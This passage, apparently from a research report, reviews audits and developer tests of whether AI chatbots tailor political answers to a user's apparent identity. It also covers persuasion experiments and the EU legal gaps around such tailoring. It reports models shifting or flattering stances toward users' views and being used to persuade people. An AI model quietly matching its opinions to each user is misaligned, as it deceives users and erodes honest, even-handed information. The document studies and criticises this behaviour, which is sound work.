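An audit can still miss tailoring that happens outside the model. Timoneda reached the three commercial models through their developers' APIs and ran the other three locally, which left out the consumer apps' standing instructions and stored memories. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that Claude and ChatGPT both let users share personal information and both store memories about them. Testing for tailoring based on this information would require accounts with a history, which takes more time than sending scripted messages to a model.

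### Published audits and developers' own tests

Academic researchers have already run large audits that vary who the user appears to be. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses from six models. Fu and colleagues described each user as one of nine political types that the Pew Research Center identified in 2021. In Timoneda's 7,500 conversations, users instead revealed their identity through their opinions. All three audits found that at least some systems changed their political answers depending on the user.

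Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok, xAI's chatbot. With refusals counted as neutral, the average score on the ten-point abortion scale changed little, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, close to full support for legal abortion. Grok 4.3's answers to the same users scored between 3.9 and 4.7. The exact figures are uncertain because only one model scored these replies and Grok 3 usually refused until pressed. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. Audits therefore need to be repeated at each release.

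OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrasing each topic in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking graded the replies from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Strongly charged liberal prompts moved the models furthest from neutrality.

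A slanted prompt hints at the user's politics, so the grade for amplifying a slant captures some tailoring. But the question changes along with the apparent user, and the same question is never asked as two different people. One version asks what role the border plays in security and humanitarian concerns, and another asks about the biggest costs of an open border, so different answers may be entirely proper.

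OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any sign of political bias. That still allows up to 100,000 in every billion, and most conversations aren't about politics. A bigger limitation for detecting tailoring is that the method grades each reply separately, so it can miss replies that each look acceptable but lean towards different users' views.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes opposing requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy, and a Claude model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful. The scores for even-handedness were:

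| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The models ran with different settings, and GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, so small differences in score mean little. The test measures whether a model serves both sides equally well when asked, which is closer to measuring steerable pluralism than to checking whether the model tailors its answers to the user. Some prompts imitate how people with different leanings might ask for help, but the request still changes with the apparent user, and each test covers a single reply. So a system could score 100 percent and still give conservatives and liberals different answers to the same question.

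Claude models refused only 3 to 5 percent of Anthropic's requests, but Claude Opus 4.8 declined to take a position in 92 percent of its answers about abortion in Timoneda's study. The rates differ because Anthropic asked for essays arguing one side, whereas Timoneda asked the model to state a view and counted a balanced answer without a verdict as a refusal.

### Whether tailored messages persuade more

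*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of whether tailoring persuades people, found only a small effect. This matters because much of the worry about tailoring assumes that it persuades. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with models that argued for an assigned political position. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt. Others had additional training on this information and nine demographic and political details, or used a reward model trained on the same data to choose between possible replies.

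Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and its effect was below 1 point for every method in every experiment. Telling the model to rely on information moved opinions 2.29 points more than a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so knowing who the person was helped about as much as one or two more claims.

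Other studies have had different results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. *Personalized to Persuade* cites another in which a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans, and suggests that results differ because studies use personal information in different ways. The 2025 experiments are far larger and cover three methods, so their small average effect is the best current estimate of how much personalisation helps to change opinions.

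In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models used the same information-heavy strategy for everyone, without tailoring it by group, and moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The models' advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups tested. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, which suggests that the volume of information was the main cause. The effect faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

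However, these experiments may be weak evidence about hidden tailoring by group, because they measure how well a model moves people towards a position the researchers chose. A tailoring assistant shifts its answers towards the user's views, and the experiments didn't measure whether that makes people more certain of what they already think.

Such an assistant could also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with a persuasive model raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the small effect of personalisation on opinions may not hold for actions. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and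 behaviour mainly among those who already had. An assistant that agrees with its users would mostly be talking to supporters. Nobody has tested whether tailored agreement leads them to act, and participants in these studies were paid to talk to a model instructed to persuade.

### What the rules cover

Developers' published rules deal with political opinions in general more than with differences between users. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has sections headed "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits", and a rule against changing stance merely to agree with a user. OpenAI's bias test allows a model to match the user's tone but requires its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, and has trained it not to produce targeting strategies based on political ideology.

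These principles count against hidden tailoring, but Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post covers how a system should treat a user whose political identity it has inferred. Anthropic's standards also don't bind companies that build products on Claude. These companies may configure it to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. Persona prompting requires only control over the instructions sent to the model, which these companies have.

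Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when they meet several conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Secretly using tailored falsehoods to keep people from voting might qualify. An assistant that quietly agrees with each user about a carbon tax probably wouldn't, because the harm to any one person is small and hard to prove. Tailoring that emerges by accident from training on ratings is even harder to call "purposefully" manipulative.

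The Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not require them to disclose that the system adapts its opinions to the user. Such disclosure could reduce the system's influence, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to persuade them, even though its claims were mostly accurate.

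Data-protection law covers the guess about the user. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. A stored note that a user is probably a Democrat would therefore very likely need a legal justification, even if the user never mentioned a party. A group's answer shares are not personal data, so the law doesn't restrict a model trained only on them.

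This leaves a gap for groups not defined by politics. Region, age and income are not among the GDPR's specially protected categories, but opinions differ along all three. An assistant could give people in one region that region's typical opinions without recording a guess about their politics. The company would still need a lawful basis for using the data and would have to tell users how it uses it, but it would not need the stricter justification required for political opinions. Users can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, but if the system guesses a user's group during a single reply and never stores the guess, the company may have no record of it to provide.
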